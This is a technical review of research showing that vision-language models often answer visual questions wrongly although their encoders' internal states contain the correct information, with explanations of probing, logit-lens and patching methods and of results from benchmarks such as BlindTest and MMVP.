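# Vision-language models failing to report information their visual encoders contain

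## How a vision-language model turns an image into an answer, and how its inner states are read

A vision-language model (VLM) takes an image and text as input and produces text, for example to describe a photograph, read a document or answer a question about a picture. When asked the colour of a banana that has been recoloured blue, a VLM may answer "yellow", as if it had not seen the blue. But when Nooralahzadeh, Rohanian and colleagues (2026) trained a small classifier on the internal states of such models in *Arbitration Failure, Not Perceptual Blindness*, it recovered "blue" about as well where the model had answered "yellow" as where it had answered "blue".

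Researchers interpret these findings in three ways. Some hold that the language half of the model fails to use what it receives. Others hold that the vision half, or its connection to the language half, often loses the needed detail. A third, more sceptical group questions the measurement, because a classifier with its own training and labels can extract information that plays no part in the model's answer and that the model could not easily use. Judging between these positions requires knowing how the model gets from image to answer and what each measuring tool can establish about that process. The tools need access to internal states, which only open-weight models provide, so the evidence comes from those models, mostly with 2 to 72 billion parameters.

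### From image to answer

Most current VLMs consist of a vision encoder, a projector and a language model. Older designs fed words and image regions into one shared network or fused two networks partway through, according to the survey *Can VLMs Actually See and Read?* (Sim, Zhang and colleagues, 2025).

The vision encoder cuts the image into a grid of small squares, the patches, and converts the pixels of each patch into a vector, a long list of numbers. It adds a code for the patch's position and passes all the vectors through a stack of layers. In each layer the vectors exchange information through a mechanism called attention, which Liu, Kamath and colleagues (2025), in *Visual Representations inside the Language Model*, set out step by step. From every vector the layer computes a query, a key and a value. It compares each query with all the keys and forms a weighted average of the values,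 with the largest weights where query and key match best:

Attention(Q, K, V) = softmax(QKᵀ / √d) V

Here Q, K and V collect the queries, keys and values, d is the length of a key, and softmax turns the comparison scores into positive weights that sum to one. The encoder can use information from every patch when it computes each patch's vector, so the vector for a piece of car door also reflects the rest of the car. The information these vectors preserve depends on the encoder's training. CLIP and SigLIP, two common encoders, were trained on images paired with text, while DINOv2 was trained on images alone. CLIP and SigLIP may therefore encode details that captions seldom mention only weakly.

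The projector converts the encoder's vectors into visual tokens, which are inputs of the size and kind that the language model processes. Visual tokens stand for parts of the image much as text tokens stand for pieces of words. *Qwen3-VL Technical Report* (Qwen Team, 2025) describes a recent open-weight family in which a two-layer network merges each 2×2 block of encoder vectors into one visual token. *Unveiling the Visual Counting Bottleneck in Vision-Language Models* (Pang, Hou and colleagues, 2026) reports that the patches in these models measure 16×16 pixels. Each token therefore covers a square of 32×32 pixels, and everything this route transmits about that square has to fit into a single vector. A 640×480 image yields 1,200 patches and reaches the language model as 300 visual tokens.

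Qwen3-VL has an additional route that takes features from three levels of the encoder, passes them through separate mergers and adds them to the visual tokens' states in the first three layers of the language model. *Counting Circuits* (2026) compares architectures and describes a more direct connection between the CLIP encoder and the language model in LLaVA-1.5, an older model that many of the studies use. Because the connection differs between models, a loss found in one projector need not occur in another.

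VLMs also differ in how they are trained. The Qwen Team first trained the merger with the encoder and the language model frozen, then trained all three together. In *Hidden in plain sight*, Fu, Bonnen and colleagues (2025) worked mainly with VLMs whose encoders stayed frozen throughout training. Because a frozen encoder is identical inside the VLM and on its own, any difference in performance between the two must arise after the encoder.

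The language model receives one long sequence. The usual order, which *Direct Visual Grounding by Directing Attention of Visual Tokens* (2025) sets out, is a system prompt (general instructions in text), then the visual tokens, then the question. The language model also works by attention, but with a restriction: each position can draw only on itself and on earlier positions. In the formula this takes the form of an added term,

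Attention(Q, K, V) = softmax(QKᵀ / √d + M) V

where M is zero for permitted positions and minus infinity for later ones, which gives the later ones a weight of zero. The name for this is causal attention. It has a consequence that matters for everything that follows. The image comes before the question, so the visual tokens cannot depend on the question. The tokens for a street scene consist of exactly the same numbers whether the user goes on to ask for the colour of the traffic light or the number of cyclists. Veikherman, Ventura and colleagues (2026), in *Encoded but Unused*, rely on this when they treat the visual tokens as a record of the image alone. The restriction concerns order, not the type of token: *Aligning What Vision-Language Models See and Perceive with Adaptive Information Flow* (2026) points out that visual tokens can attend to text that precedes them, and Liu and colleagues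 deliberately place text before the image in order to change its visual tokens.

The model thus has to encode the image before it processes the question, and later positions have to select the relevant information. The question tokens can attend to the visual tokens and collect information from them, and *Read Together, Answer Apart* (2026) traces such a transfer in the early-to-middle layers. The last position of the prompt, called the answer position, can attend to both the question tokens and the visual tokens. *Seen but Unsaid* (Zhaoning Zhang, 2026) explains that open VLMs encode each image separately, so any comparison between two images has to happen inside the language model, where tokens of the second image can attend to those of the first.

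At each position the model keeps a vector called the hidden state, and every layer adds its output to this vector. After the last layer, the model rescales the hidden state at the answer position and multiplies it by a matrix with one row for each token in its vocabulary. This gives every possible next token a score, called a logit, and softmax turns the scores into probabilities. In the simplest setting, the model outputs the highest-scoring token, appends it to the sequence and repeats the procedure. For a multiple-choice question, the first token may be just a letter. Information in a visual token can affect that letter only if attention carries it to the answer position, either directly or through other positions.

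### Tools for reading the inner states

A readout is any method that extracts an answer from a model's internal states without using its text output. The most common readout is the probe, a small classifier. The researcher runs the VLM on many images with known labels, stores the hidden states at a chosen layer and position, and trains the classifier to predict the label from them, keeping the VLM's own weights frozen. The researcher then tests the probe on images not used in training. A linear probe computes a score w·h + b for each candidate answer c, where h is the hidden state and the weights w and the constant b belong to c, and picks the answer with the highest score. Pang and colleagues, for example, use images of Go boards and apply a single yes/no probe to the encoder's vector for each grid point to predict whether a black stone lies there. Adding up the yes predictions gives a count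 of the black stones without using the language model.

How much a probe's success shows depends on which positions the probe reads. An input-matched probe reads only the positions from which the model itself answers, typically the answer position. A privileged readout receives information that the model has to find for itself. For example, if a researcher gives a probe the visual tokens inside a box around the traffic light, its task is easier than the model's because it doesn't have to locate the traffic light. Zhaoning Zhang uses the privileged readout to measure what information the visual tokens hold, and the input-matched probe to measure what information has reached the position where the answer forms.

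Some readouts need no training. In one task that Fu and colleagues use, the first image has one marked point and the second has four, labelled A to D, and the correct option marks the matching part of the object. The readout picks the option whose encoder vector has the highest cosine similarity to the vector for the reference point. Cosine similarity is the cosine of the angle between two vectors, and it equals 1 when they point the same way. A similar readout can find the odd one out among several pictures by choosing the one with the lowest average similarity to the rest. Because these readouts have no weights to fit, they cannot learn the task from labelled examples, and a high score means that the encoder already gives matching items more similar vectors. The point-matching readout is still privileged, because someone gives it the locations of the points. A low score is only weak evidence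 that the information is missing, since it may be present in a form that overall similarity does not pick up.

The logit lens applies the model's final output step to an earlier layer. Genpei Zhang (2026), in *Encoded but Disconnected*, writes it as softmax(W φ(h)), where h is the hidden state at the chosen layer, φ the model's final rescaling and W its output matrix. The result is a ranking of words, as though the model had stopped at that layer. Applied to the answer position, the lens lets a researcher follow two competing answers from layer to layer. Veikherman and colleagues apply it to visual tokens, where it lists the words ranked highest for a patch of the image. One answer can correspond to several vocabulary entries ("blue", "Blue", the same word with a leading space), so Nooralahzadeh and colleagues track six forms of each answer. Intermediate layers also need not store information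 in the format that the output step expects, so a word that does not rank highly may still be encoded. A variant called the tuned lens, which *MicroLens* (2026) lists as a related method, learns a correction for each layer, which makes it a trained readout. If a researcher searches a dozen layers for one that ranks the right answer to a yes/no question first, uninformative states have many chances to produce a match by luck.

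Probes, similarity readouts and the logit lens only read a model's states. To find out whether a state influences the answer, researchers have to change it. In activation patching, they run the model on one input (the donor) and save the hidden states at some layer, then run it on another input (the receiver) and overwrite selected states with the saved ones. The rest of the run proceeds as usual. In the banana case, the donor is the yellow banana and the receiver is the blue one. A change of answer from "blue" to "yellow" indicates that the output depends on something in the replaced states.

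The donor and the positions replaced determine what a patch can show. If the donor and the receiver have the same correct answer, a corrected output may mean only that the patch copied the donor's finished answer, so Genpei Zhang tests only pairs with different correct answers. Replacing the states at every position of a layer proves little about location, because the later layers then have only the donor's states to work on, and if the two prompts are otherwise the same, the first word of the output must be the donor's. A successful patch at only a few positions is better evidence of location, but a failed one is weaker evidence, because information spread over hundreds of visual tokens can survive the replacement of one position.

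Steering adds a direction to the model's hidden states during a run. Nooralahzadeh and colleagues compute this direction by subtracting the average state for ordinary images from the average state for altered versions of them. They then add a multiple of it at every position. If the answers change, the direction can influence the output, but this does not show that the model relies on it in ordinary operation. Any sufficiently large addition may also disturb an answer, so a fair test includes random directions of the same size.

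In the blind baseline, the researcher replaces the image with a blank one and asks the same question. Some questions give away their answers in the wording, and a model can favour an answer because of its text training alone (a language prior). Sim and colleagues give the example of a model that selects the "correct" option for an all-black image. Researchers should therefore compare stated accuracy with the blind baseline as well as with chance. Probes need the same check, because hidden states at the answer position also contain information from the question. If a probe still succeeds on states from a blank image, it did not get its answer from the picture.

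### The shuffled-label control, and why readable does not mean used

A probe is itself trained, so its accuracy depends on its own ability to learn as well as on the states it reads. *Designing and Interpreting Probes with Control Tasks* (Hewitt and Liang, 2019) points out that if a representation keeps all the information in its input, a sufficiently powerful probe with enough training data can learn any task from it. A large network probing even the raw pixels could "find" every object in them.

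Their remedy comes from work on text. Alongside the real task, such as labelling words as nouns or verbs, they give the same probe a control task in which each word in the vocabulary has a random label that stays the same wherever the word occurs. Because the labels are random, the probe can succeed only by recognising individual words and memorising their labels. The probe's selectivity is its accuracy on the real task minus its accuracy on the control. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026) notes, in an overview of interpretability methods, that when selectivity is low, one cannot tell whether the probe has exploited spurious features. A linear probe is less able to memorise than a network with hidden layers, which is one reason to prefer it. However, *Probing via Prompting* (2022) objects that accuracy on the control also depends on the representation, since some representations make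 the random labels easier to learn.

A simpler control for image questions is to shuffle the correct answers among the training images, train the same probe on them and test it on new images. Zhaoning Zhang, for example, accepts one type of trained probe only if it beats shuffled labels by at least five percentage points. This control tests less than the original, where words recur between training and test and a probe can score well by memorising their labels. A probe can't memorise the label of a new image, so its score on the control should be near chance however powerful it is. The control does show how much of a score could come from uneven answers (if 40% of the answers are A, a probe can score 40% by always choosing A) or from reporting the best of many layers. But it can't detect a probe that relies on a real but irrelevant pattern. If most glass objects in a collection of photographs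 are windows, a probe for "glass" may detect windows instead, and shuffling the labels removes that pattern along with any other link between the images and the answers.

Even a probe that passes every such check shows only that the information is available to the probe. The probe has its own weights, fitted to one question using labelled examples, so it may draw on a direction in the hidden state that the model's later layers ignore or use for some other purpose. Genpei Zhang accordingly defines an "encoded" answer by what the logit lens displays, and does not claim that the model "knows the answer". A direct test is to remove the probe's direction from the hidden state and see whether the output changes, with random directions of equal size removed for comparison. If the output doesn't change, it did not depend on what the probe read at that layer and position, though the model may have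 used the same fact elsewhere. A linear probe can also miss information that the model does use but combines in a more complicated way.

### The readout gap

The readout gap is the accuracy of a readout minus the accuracy of the model's stated answers on the same items. For example, if a VLM answers 60 of 200 four-option questions correctly (30%) and a probe on its internal states gets 164 right (82%), the readout gap is 82 − 30 = 52 points. If a control probe trained on shuffled labels gets 52 right (26%), the first probe's margin over the control is 82 − 26 = 56 points. This margin measures how much training on real labels improves the probe's accuracy.

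Suppose also that the probe is right on 110 of the 140 questions that the model gets wrong. All the counts then follow:

| Invented example | Model right | Model wrong | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Probe right | 54 | 110 | 164 |
| Probe wrong | 6 | 30 | 36 |
| Total | 60 | 140 | 200 |

The 52-point gap is a net figure. The probe alone is correct on 110 items and the model alone on 6, a difference of 104 items. Two systems that err on entirely different questions could have a gap of zero, so the breakdown by item is more informative than the gap alone.

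The probe gives the right answer in 110 of the model's 140 errors, or 79%, compared with the 25% expected from guessing. Some of those 110 are lucky guesses. If the probe either reads the answer correctly or picks one of the four options at random, the 110 consist of 100 correct readings and 10 lucky guesses, a quarter of the remaining 40 cases. Under that assumption, the answer is readable in 71% of the model's errors.

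Even 25% can be too low a baseline, because the model's errors are not a random sample of questions. If a model always answers A, the correct answer to each question it misses is B, C or D, so a probe that guesses among those three would get about a third right without using any information from the image. The distortion is larger on yes/no questions, where the correct answer is "no" whenever the model wrongly answers "yes". The control probe should therefore be tested on the same 140 questions as the real one.

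A bias of this sort can also produce part of the gap. A model's four letter scores may contain the right information and still give the wrong answer because A receives a constant bonus. Zhaoning Zhang calibrates the output with a simple correction, fitted on separate items, that converts the four scores into an answer. The probe has to beat this corrected answer. If calibration closes the gap, the information had reached the output and the error arose in the last step, choosing a letter.

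### Three places where an answer can fail

An error can have three sources. The encoder may not have encoded the evidence, for instance because the object is too small for the patch grid or because training did not reward preserving the detail. The evidence may be present in the encoder's output but get lost in the projector or in the layers of the language model. Or it may be present in the language model but go unused. The first problem calls for a better encoder, the second for a better connection, and the third for further training of the language model.

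Veikherman and colleagues reduce these to two categories. In a representation failure, the model's representations lack the evidence for the right answer. In a utilization failure, the evidence is encoded but the model does not use it successfully. They look for the evidence in the language model's visual tokens, so a detail lost in the projector counts as a representation failure even if the encoder captured it. A detail that stays in the visual tokens but never reaches the answer position counts as a utilization failure, even though an input-matched probe at the answer position would not detect it.

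Comparing readouts at successive stages can help locate where a failure arises, but a fall in probe accuracy does not prove that information was lost. The later stage may hold the same information in a form that a linear probe cannot extract. Accuracy can also rise without any information being added. If the encoder's output is the model's only source of information about the image, later visual tokens cannot contain more about the image than that output does, but a linear probe may do better on them because the intervening layers have made the information easier to separate.

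## Answers readable from the vision encoder that the full model gets wrong

The most direct test for a failure after the encoder is to compare a readout of the encoder's output with the full model's answers to the same kind of question. Rahmanzadehgervi, Bolton and colleagues made this comparison for simple drawings of lines and circles in *Vision language models are blind* (2024). Fu and colleagues later did the same for photographs, paintings and views of objects, with more tasks and controls.

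### BlindTest and its probes

BlindTest, a benchmark by Rahmanzadehgervi and colleagues, has seven tasks that a five-year-old could solve. The model has to count how often two lines cross (never, once or twice), decide whether two circles touch or overlap, name the letter inside a red oval, and count interlocking circles or pentagons, nested squares, the rows and columns of a grid, and the coloured paths between two stations on a simplified subway map. Four commercial models from 2024 (GPT-4o, Gemini 1.5 Pro, Claude 3 Sonnet and Claude 3.5 Sonnet) averaged 58.07%, compared with 24% for guessing. Claude 3.5 Sonnet did best, with 77.84%. Newer models have long since replaced all four, so these scores are out of date.

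The models seem to have understood the questions, because Claude 3.5 Sonnet's accuracy at counting circles rose from 66% when they interlocked to 100% when they stood further apart. Expectations also affected the answers. Gemini 1.5 Pro answered "5" for 99.74% of the images with more than five circles but only 10.94% of those with more than five pentagons, a difference Rahmanzadehgervi and colleagues attribute to the five rings of the Olympic logo.

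In the abstract of the 2024 conference version, Rahmanzadehgervi and colleagues suspected that the failures came from converting images into tokens. By the March 2025 revision, they attributed the failures to the language model instead, based on linear probes of two small open models. These were LLaVA-OneVision, which has 0.5 billion parameters and a SigLIP encoder, and Phi-3.5-vision, which has 4.2 billion and a CLIP encoder. They averaged each image's patch vectors into a single vector and trained separate probes on the vectors from just before and just after the projector. For the circle task, they trained on 8,880 new images and tested on another 1,110. For the line task, they trained on 4,410 and tested on another 945.

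| Model and encoder | Task | Probe before projector | Probe after projector | Model's answers | Guessing |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| LLaVA-OneVision 0.5B, SigLIP | Line crossings | 99.47% | 99.58% | 33.14% | 33.33% |
| LLaVA-OneVision 0.5B, SigLIP | Two circles | 99.82% | 99.73% | 73.21% | 50% |
| Phi-3.5-vision 4.2B, CLIP | Line crossings | 100% | 100% | 37.78% | 33.33% |
| Phi-3.5-vision 4.2B, CLIP | Two circles | 100% | 100% | 83.63% | 50% |

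In their text, Rahmanzadehgervi and colleagues credit the 99.47% to CLIP. This must be a slip, because the model scores beside it, 33.14% and 73.21%, are those of LLaVA-OneVision 0.5B, as the results in their workshop paper *Vision language models fail to translate detailed visual features into words* confirm. On the accompanying poster, they list 99.82% and 99.73% for that model, along with figures for two later stages: 97.11% after the first layer of the language model and 99.52% at the last. The argument holds for either encoder, since both supplied almost everything the probes needed.

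The probe used an average over all patches and was given no information about which ones mattered, so it had less of an advantage than many later readouts. But it was trained on thousands of labelled drawings from the same generator as its test images, while the model had no such training. The probe and the model were also tested on different images, so their answers can't be compared item by item. In a transfer test, a probe trained on circles with a very small gap or overlap was also perfect on circles with a large one, but accuracy was at least 18% worse in the opposite direction. A probe can thus learn a rule that separates the easy cases but fails on the hard ones, and it learns the better rule only if its training includes hard examples.

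Rahmanzadehgervi and colleagues also tried giving a VLM comparable training. They fine-tuned Bunny, an 8-billion-parameter model that they had not probed, on 10,000 to 100,000 circle images with equal numbers of yes and no answers. Before fine-tuning, its accuracy was 17.1% on the question about overlap and 11.7% on the one about touching. Fine-tuning raised it to at most 36.8%, even though the training error was close to zero. In some runs the model produced only the end-of-text token. Scores this far below 50% on a yes/no question suggest broken output at least as much as missing information, so the experiment is weak evidence either way.

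The 72-billion-parameter version of LLaVA-OneVision has the same SigLIP encoder as the 0.5-billion version, but it scored 83.48% versus 73.21% on the circles, 45.33% versus 33.14% on the lines, and 38.14% versus 6.25% on the circled letter. The larger language model evidently makes better use of similar visual input. On the lines, it still scores far below a linear probe on the smallest model.

### Four encoders, six tasks

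Fu and colleagues wanted to vary only the encoder, so they used four VLMs that Karamcheti, Nair and colleagues (2024) had released with *Prismatic VLMs*, a systematic study of VLM design. All four combine the 7-billion-parameter Vicuna v1.5 language model with a two-layer projector. Their encoders are DINOv2, CLIP, SigLIP and a model trained to classify labelled photographs from ImageNet.

Fu and colleagues write that both the encoder and the language model were frozen, but the training procedure they cite, from Karamcheti and colleagues, freezes only the encoder and trains the projector and language model together. This difference affects how to interpret the results, because nobody would expect a language model with no training on images to make full use of them.

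The six tasks come from existing benchmarks. Fu and colleagues chose them because a person can solve them by looking, without specialist knowledge. For each task, they needed a way to get an answer from the encoder alone.

In the depth task, a photograph shows two objects in coloured boxes, and the question is which is closer to the camera. To read depth from the encoder, Fu and colleagues trained a decoder called DPT, which uses features from four of the encoder's layers to predict the depth of every pixel. They trained it for ten epochs (passes through the data) on NYUv2, a collection of indoor images with measured depths. They then averaged the predicted depth inside each box and compared the two averages.

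In three tasks, the model must choose which of four lettered points matches a marked point in another image. In semantic correspondence, the match is the same part of a different object, such as the left leg of another animal. In object affordance, the match is a part with the same function, such as a handle. In low-level matching, the match is the same physical spot in a scene photographed under different light or from a different viewpoint. All three tasks use the untrained cosine comparison at the marked points as the readout.

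The 3D object awareness task presents three or four images, all but one of which show the same object from different angles. The readout is the untrained odd-one-out comparison, with one summary vector per image. In the art style task, the question is which of two paintings shares the style of a reference painting. Fu and colleagues arrange the encoder's patch vectors in a matrix F, with one row per feature and one column per patch, and compute

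G = F Fᵀ, so that Gᵢⱼ = Σₚ Fᵢₚ Fⱼₚ

where the sum runs over all patches p. An entry Gᵢⱼ is large when features i and j tend to be strong in the same patches. Because the sum discards the position of each patch, G describes texture and brushwork more than layout. The readout chooses the painting whose G has the smaller mean squared difference from the reference.

Each cell below gives the accuracy of the encoder readout, then of the full model, then of the full model with a blank image, all in percent.

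| Task (guessing) | DINOv2 | ImageNet encoder | CLIP | SigLIP |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Low-level matching (25) | 81.9 / 17.0 / 25.1 | 71.9 / 28.7 / 24.3 | 53.2 / 18.1 / 24.5 | 63.2 / 24.6 / 24.0 |
| Semantic correspondence (25) | 53.6 / 22.5 / 29.8 | 42.8 / 30.4 / 31.6 | 38.4 / 29.7 / 29.8 | 39.1 / 30.4 / 31.5 |
| Object affordance (25) | 41.1 / 15.5 / 15.4 | 38.0 / 17.8 / 16.8 | 29.5 / 17.1 / 14.9 | 24.8 / 14.7 / 16.0 |
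| Depth order (50) | 88.7 / 65.3 / 59.7 | 87.0 / 64.0 / 59.3 | 85.2 / 62.3 / 61.8 | 84.0 / 66.3 / 61.2 |
| Art style (50) | 67.5 / 53.0 / 44.6 | 74.4 / 53.0 / 44.0 | 76.1 / 53.8 / 43.9 | 74.4 / 42.7 / 42.8 |
| 3D object awareness (about 33) | 59.8 / 31.5 / 31.1 | 48.2 / 31.1 / 31.3 | 50.3 / 32.8 / 30.7 | 58.7 / 32.0 / 30.7 |

The readout beats the full model in all 24 comparisons. The gap is widest for DINOv2 on low-level matching, where the readout from the encoder's vectors is correct in 81.9% of cases and the full model scores below chance. Averaged over the four encoders, accuracy on low-level matching is 45.5 points lower for the full model than for the readout. Fu and colleagues name depth order as the task with the smallest drop, 21.7 points, but in their figures the drop is smaller for semantic correspondence (15.2) and object affordance (17.1).

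Not every gap in the table is evidence of unused information. On object affordance, the SigLIP readout gets 24.8%, about what guessing would give, and it leads by ten points only because the full model scores 14.7%. A model can fall that far below chance by favouring an answer letter that is rarely correct. The main evidence for unused information comes from the depth task and the matching tasks with strong readouts.

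Fu and colleagues found the same kind of drop in Qwen-VL, Phi-3-V and InternVL, whose developers trained the encoder for use in the VLM. The gap is therefore not limited to models with frozen encoders, though all of these models are several generations old.

### The changed ranking of encoders

DINOv2 is the best encoder by direct readout in five of the six tasks, all but art style, yet it is not the best in any of them inside a VLM. This matters for choosing encoders because developers often rank them by the performance of the finished VLM. Karamcheti and colleagues compared the same four types of encoder this way on twelve benchmarks and found CLIP and SigLIP clearly ahead. They offered two possible reasons: CLIP and SigLIP learned from images paired with text, and their training images included sketches and diagrams that the other two encoders had not seen. Fu and colleagues consider the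 general preference for CLIP-like encoders premature, since a VLM's score may depend more on how well the language model uses an encoder's output than on what that output contains.

The change in ranking is weaker evidence than it looks, because when four models all answer near chance, their order is mostly accidental. In 3D object awareness, the full models range from 31.1% to 32.8%, too narrow a spread to rank the encoders. The figures do show that DINOv2's large advantage in low-level matching, ten points over the next encoder and nearly 29 over CLIP, brings the full model no benefit. However, Karamcheti and colleagues got better VLMs by merging DINOv2 features with those of a text-trained encoder. Fu and colleagues doubt that such combinations address the underlying problem, but the improvement suggests that a language model can use some of what DINOv2 adds.

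### Answers with and without the image

The real image raises accuracy by more than five points over a blank image in only five of the 24 comparisons, and all five concern depth or art style. In semantic correspondence, all four models do slightly or clearly worse with the real image than with a blank one.

Fu and colleagues also compared how often each letter was the answer. The models favoured certain letters, and the charts show much the same preferences with and without an image. Fu and colleagues conclude that the models ignore the images and inherit the biases of their language models.

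Their numerical measure, however, addresses a slightly different question. It is the total variation distance between two distributions of answers,

TV(P, Q) = ½ Σ |P(c) − Q(c)|

where P(c) and Q(c) are the shares of answers that go to option c. A distance of 0 means identical shares, and a distance of 0.2 means that at least 20% of the answers in one set would have to change to produce the shares in the other. Fu and colleagues report the distance of each set of model answers from the correct answers, not the distance between sighted and blind answers:

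| Distance from the correct answers' distribution | Semantic correspondence | Low-level matching | Depth order | Object affordance | Art style | 3D object awareness |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original model | 0.337 | 0.494 | 0.043 | 0.521 | 0.259 | 0.386 |
| Blank image | 0.399 | 0.380 | 0.101 | 0.488 | 0.427 | 0.195 |
| After tuning the encoder | 0.393 | 0.500 | 0.146 | 0.593 | 0.474 | 0.161 |
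| After tuning the projector | 0.391 | 0.364 | 0.040 | 0.391 | 0.118 | 0.105 |
| After tuning the language model | 0.078 | 0.121 | 0.103 | 0.190 | 0.071 | 0.069 |

These figures still set a lower limit on the difference between sighted and blind answers. In 3D object awareness, the two distances are 0.386 and 0.195, so the two sets of answers must be at least 0.191 apart. Removing the image therefore changed the model's choice of letter on at least 19% of the questions but hardly changed its accuracy, so "ignoring the image" is too strong a description of this case.

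### Three tests of the cause

Fu and colleagues examined three possible causes of the failure: the visual information degrades as it passes through the model, the models are sensitive to the wording of the prompt, and the language model makes poor use of the visual information it receives.

They tested the first by applying the untrained readouts to the visual tokens in the projector and in every layer of the language model. The test covered the three matching tasks and art style, but not depth or 3D object awareness. The readouts worked about as well inside the language model as on the encoder's output. For art style, the model with the ImageNet encoder had more readable information in its later layers than at the start, yet only 53% of its answers were right. The main exception was the last layer, where DINOv2's readouts for object affordance and art style fell sharply and all the low-level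 matching readouts fell somewhat. Fu and colleagues suspect that the last layer loses visual detail in order to produce text. This drop cannot explain the wrong answers, because the answer position takes its information from the visual tokens as they enter the last layer, and nothing in the model uses that layer's output at those tokens.

For these four tasks, then, the projector and the language model do not destroy the information. The readouts examine only the visual tokens, so they do not show whether the information reaches the answer position.

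For the second test, Fu and colleagues placed one, five or ten trainable vectors in front of the prompt and tuned them on 1,000 examples of each task, keeping the whole VLM frozen. Such a prefix can work like an ideally worded instruction because its vectors don't have to match real words. One vector improved accuracy marginally, and five or ten added little more. Accuracy always stayed far below that of the encoder readouts, so poor phrasing is at most a small part of the problem. But a prefix can only redirect abilities the model already has, so it can't teach the model a procedure for comparing two points.

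In the third test, Fu and colleagues fine-tuned the models with LoRA, which trains small added matrices and leaves the original weights frozen. They tuned the encoder, the projector and the language model separately, on 5,000 examples of each task. They gave each component the same number of trainable parameters, 16.7 million, to keep the comparison fair. Tuning the language model brought the largest gain in accuracy on most tasks. The gain was less notable for 3D object awareness, which they attribute to the more abstract features the task requires and to training images that did not fully match the benchmark. They present the accuracies only as bar charts and give no figure for the remaining gap.

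They also compared attention before and after tuning. In the matching tasks, tuning the language model increased its attention to the reference point and the lettered options, most visibly in layers 4 to 6. Tuning the encoder or projector did not consistently have this effect. This suggests that the original model had trouble finding the relevant places in the image, a more specific problem than neglecting visual input in general.

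Tuning the language model also brought the distribution of answers closer to the correct one (see the table of distances), except in the depth task, where the original model was already close. Fu and colleagues interpret this as a weaker language prior. But a model that guessed each letter equally often, without using the image, would also come close to a balanced answer key. The 3D object awareness result looks partly like this, because the distance fell from 0.386 to 0.069 while accuracy improved much less. Tuning the projector helped too, cutting the distance from 0.259 to 0.118 in art style and from 0.386 to 0.105 in 3D object awareness.

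The accuracy gains are the stronger result. A modest adjustment to the language model improved its answers with the encoder and projector unchanged, so the visual tokens must have contained information in a form it could learn to use. A probe's success alone cannot establish this. It is harder to say whether the original model failed to use information it had or had never learned the task. Equal parameter counts also do not make the test of the three components entirely even, since only the language model turns a comparison into an answer letter.

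### How fair the comparison is

The depth readout has the most obvious advantage. Its decoder was trained on measured depths, while the model answered without additional training. The decoder also used four layers of the encoder, whereas the projector receives a single set of patch vectors. But the decoder never saw the benchmark's questions or answers during training, so it cannot have learned shortcuts such as which letter tends to be correct. The boxes also include some background, which probably lowers the readout's score.

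Fine-tuning the language model partly addresses the complaint about training, because it gives the model practice too. It doesn't address the complaint about the four layers, and the layer-by-layer test, which might have, doesn't cover depth. *Seeing Depth but Choosing Cues in Vision-Language Models* (2026) describes a later test of depth that uses a linear probe on visual tokens inside the model. The probe averages the vectors for each object, subtracts one average from the other and predicts which object is closer. It is highly accurate, even for combinations of object types absent from its training. Its accuracy drops sharply when the image changes but the question and the positions of the object tokens stay the same, which indicates that it relies on the image and not on a rule such as "cups are closer than sofas". Depth order is therefore available after the projector without an elaborate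 decoder, although the probe still needs training and outlines of the two objects.

*Anchored, Not Graded* (2026) uses probes that need no locations. They predict the slant of a textured surface from the average of all visual tokens, with an R² of 0.828 on one measure of slant and 0.988 on another, where 1 is perfect prediction and 0 is no better than always guessing the average slant. They also identify the surface's curvature with 96% accuracy. The researchers found similar results in four VLMs with different encoders, all of which answer such questions poorly, and concluded that the fault lies where vision meets language. Although these probes gain no advantage from location, they are again trained while the models are not, which still favors the probes.

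In the matching tasks, by contrast, the readouts are untrained but receive help that the VLM does not. Fu and colleagues supply the coordinates of all five points and choose the most similar vector as the answer. The VLM has to find the marked points, recognise which letter belongs to which, compare each with the reference and output the right letter. Failure at any other step would produce a gap even if the comparison went well.

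None of the paper's controls removes this advantage. The layer readouts use the same coordinates, so their success deep inside the language model shows that the point vectors remain comparable there, but not that the model can locate them. The attention maps after fine-tuning suggest that locating the points is part of the difficulty, but they don't measure how large a part. An input-matched probe such as Zhaoning Zhang's could test whether the result of the comparison reaches the answer position. *VLMs Need Words* (2026) offers another explanation for poor matching, which is that models do best when they can name what they have to match.

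In tasks with several images, the encoder readout also processes each image separately, while the four main VLMs receive the images stitched into one. To check whether this matters for 3D object awareness, Fu and colleagues gave separate images to three other VLMs that accept them. LLaVA-Next scored 34% and Phi-3 32%, both about chance. Qwen-VL scored 43%, and 45.2% with one worked example in the prompt. Stitching may therefore account for some of the failure in some models, but even with separate images, none of the three reached the encoder readouts' range of 48.2% to 59.8%. There is no such check for the matching tasks or art style.

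The choice of tasks also limits how far the result extends. Fu and colleagues mostly selected questions on which encoders do well, and they note that encoders are not sufficient for every visual task. *Eyes Wide Shut?* documents pairs of clearly different images that CLIP encodes as nearly the same. Language models can also make good use of what they receive. In experiments with three CLIP-based VLMs, *LLMs Can Compensate for Deficiencies in Visual Representations* (2025) reports that the language model could largely recover its performance after researchers blocked some of the exchange of information between visual tokens. That task concerned the meaning of what an image shows, which CLIP's training on captions rewards, whereas the largest gaps in Fu and colleagues' results concern the exact matching of points.

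## What survives between the encoder and the language model, and what is lost

Before Fu and colleagues' study, researchers had started from images that an encoder handles badly and reached the opposite conclusion about where VLMs fail. Researchers have since placed readouts at several points between the encoder and the answer. Results differ by task and model, and some apparent losses of information come from the readout itself.

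### Image pairs that CLIP confuses

In January 2024, Shengbang Tong and colleagues argued in *Eyes Wide Shut?* that the encoder was at fault. Most open VLMs of the time used a ready-made CLIP encoder. To find images that CLIP encodes badly, Tong and colleagues collected pairs with a cosine similarity above 0.95 between their CLIP vectors but below 0.6 between their DINOv2 vectors.

The MMVP benchmark has 300 questions about 150 of these pairs, such as whether a dog faces left or right. A model gets credit for a pair only if it answers correctly for both images, so guessing scores 25%. People answered 95.7% of the individual questions correctly. GPT-4V and Gemini were the only VLMs to beat guessing, and GPT-4V still scored more than 50 points below people.

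"Eyes Wide Shut?" sorts its questions into nine visual patterns, such as orientation, counting and viewpoint, to test whether newer CLIP-type encoders still have the problem. Ten CLIP-type models were tested on matching pairs of images to pairs of short descriptions. OpenAI's original CLIP got 19.3% of the pairs right, and the best of the ten got 39.3%. A model with 5 billion parameters, more than ten times as many as the original, got 33.3%. Larger models and more training data helped with only two patterns, colour and the state of objects. LLaVA-1.5 and InstructBLIP, two VLMs with CLIP encoders, tended to fail on the same patterns as CLIP, with a correlation above 0.7.

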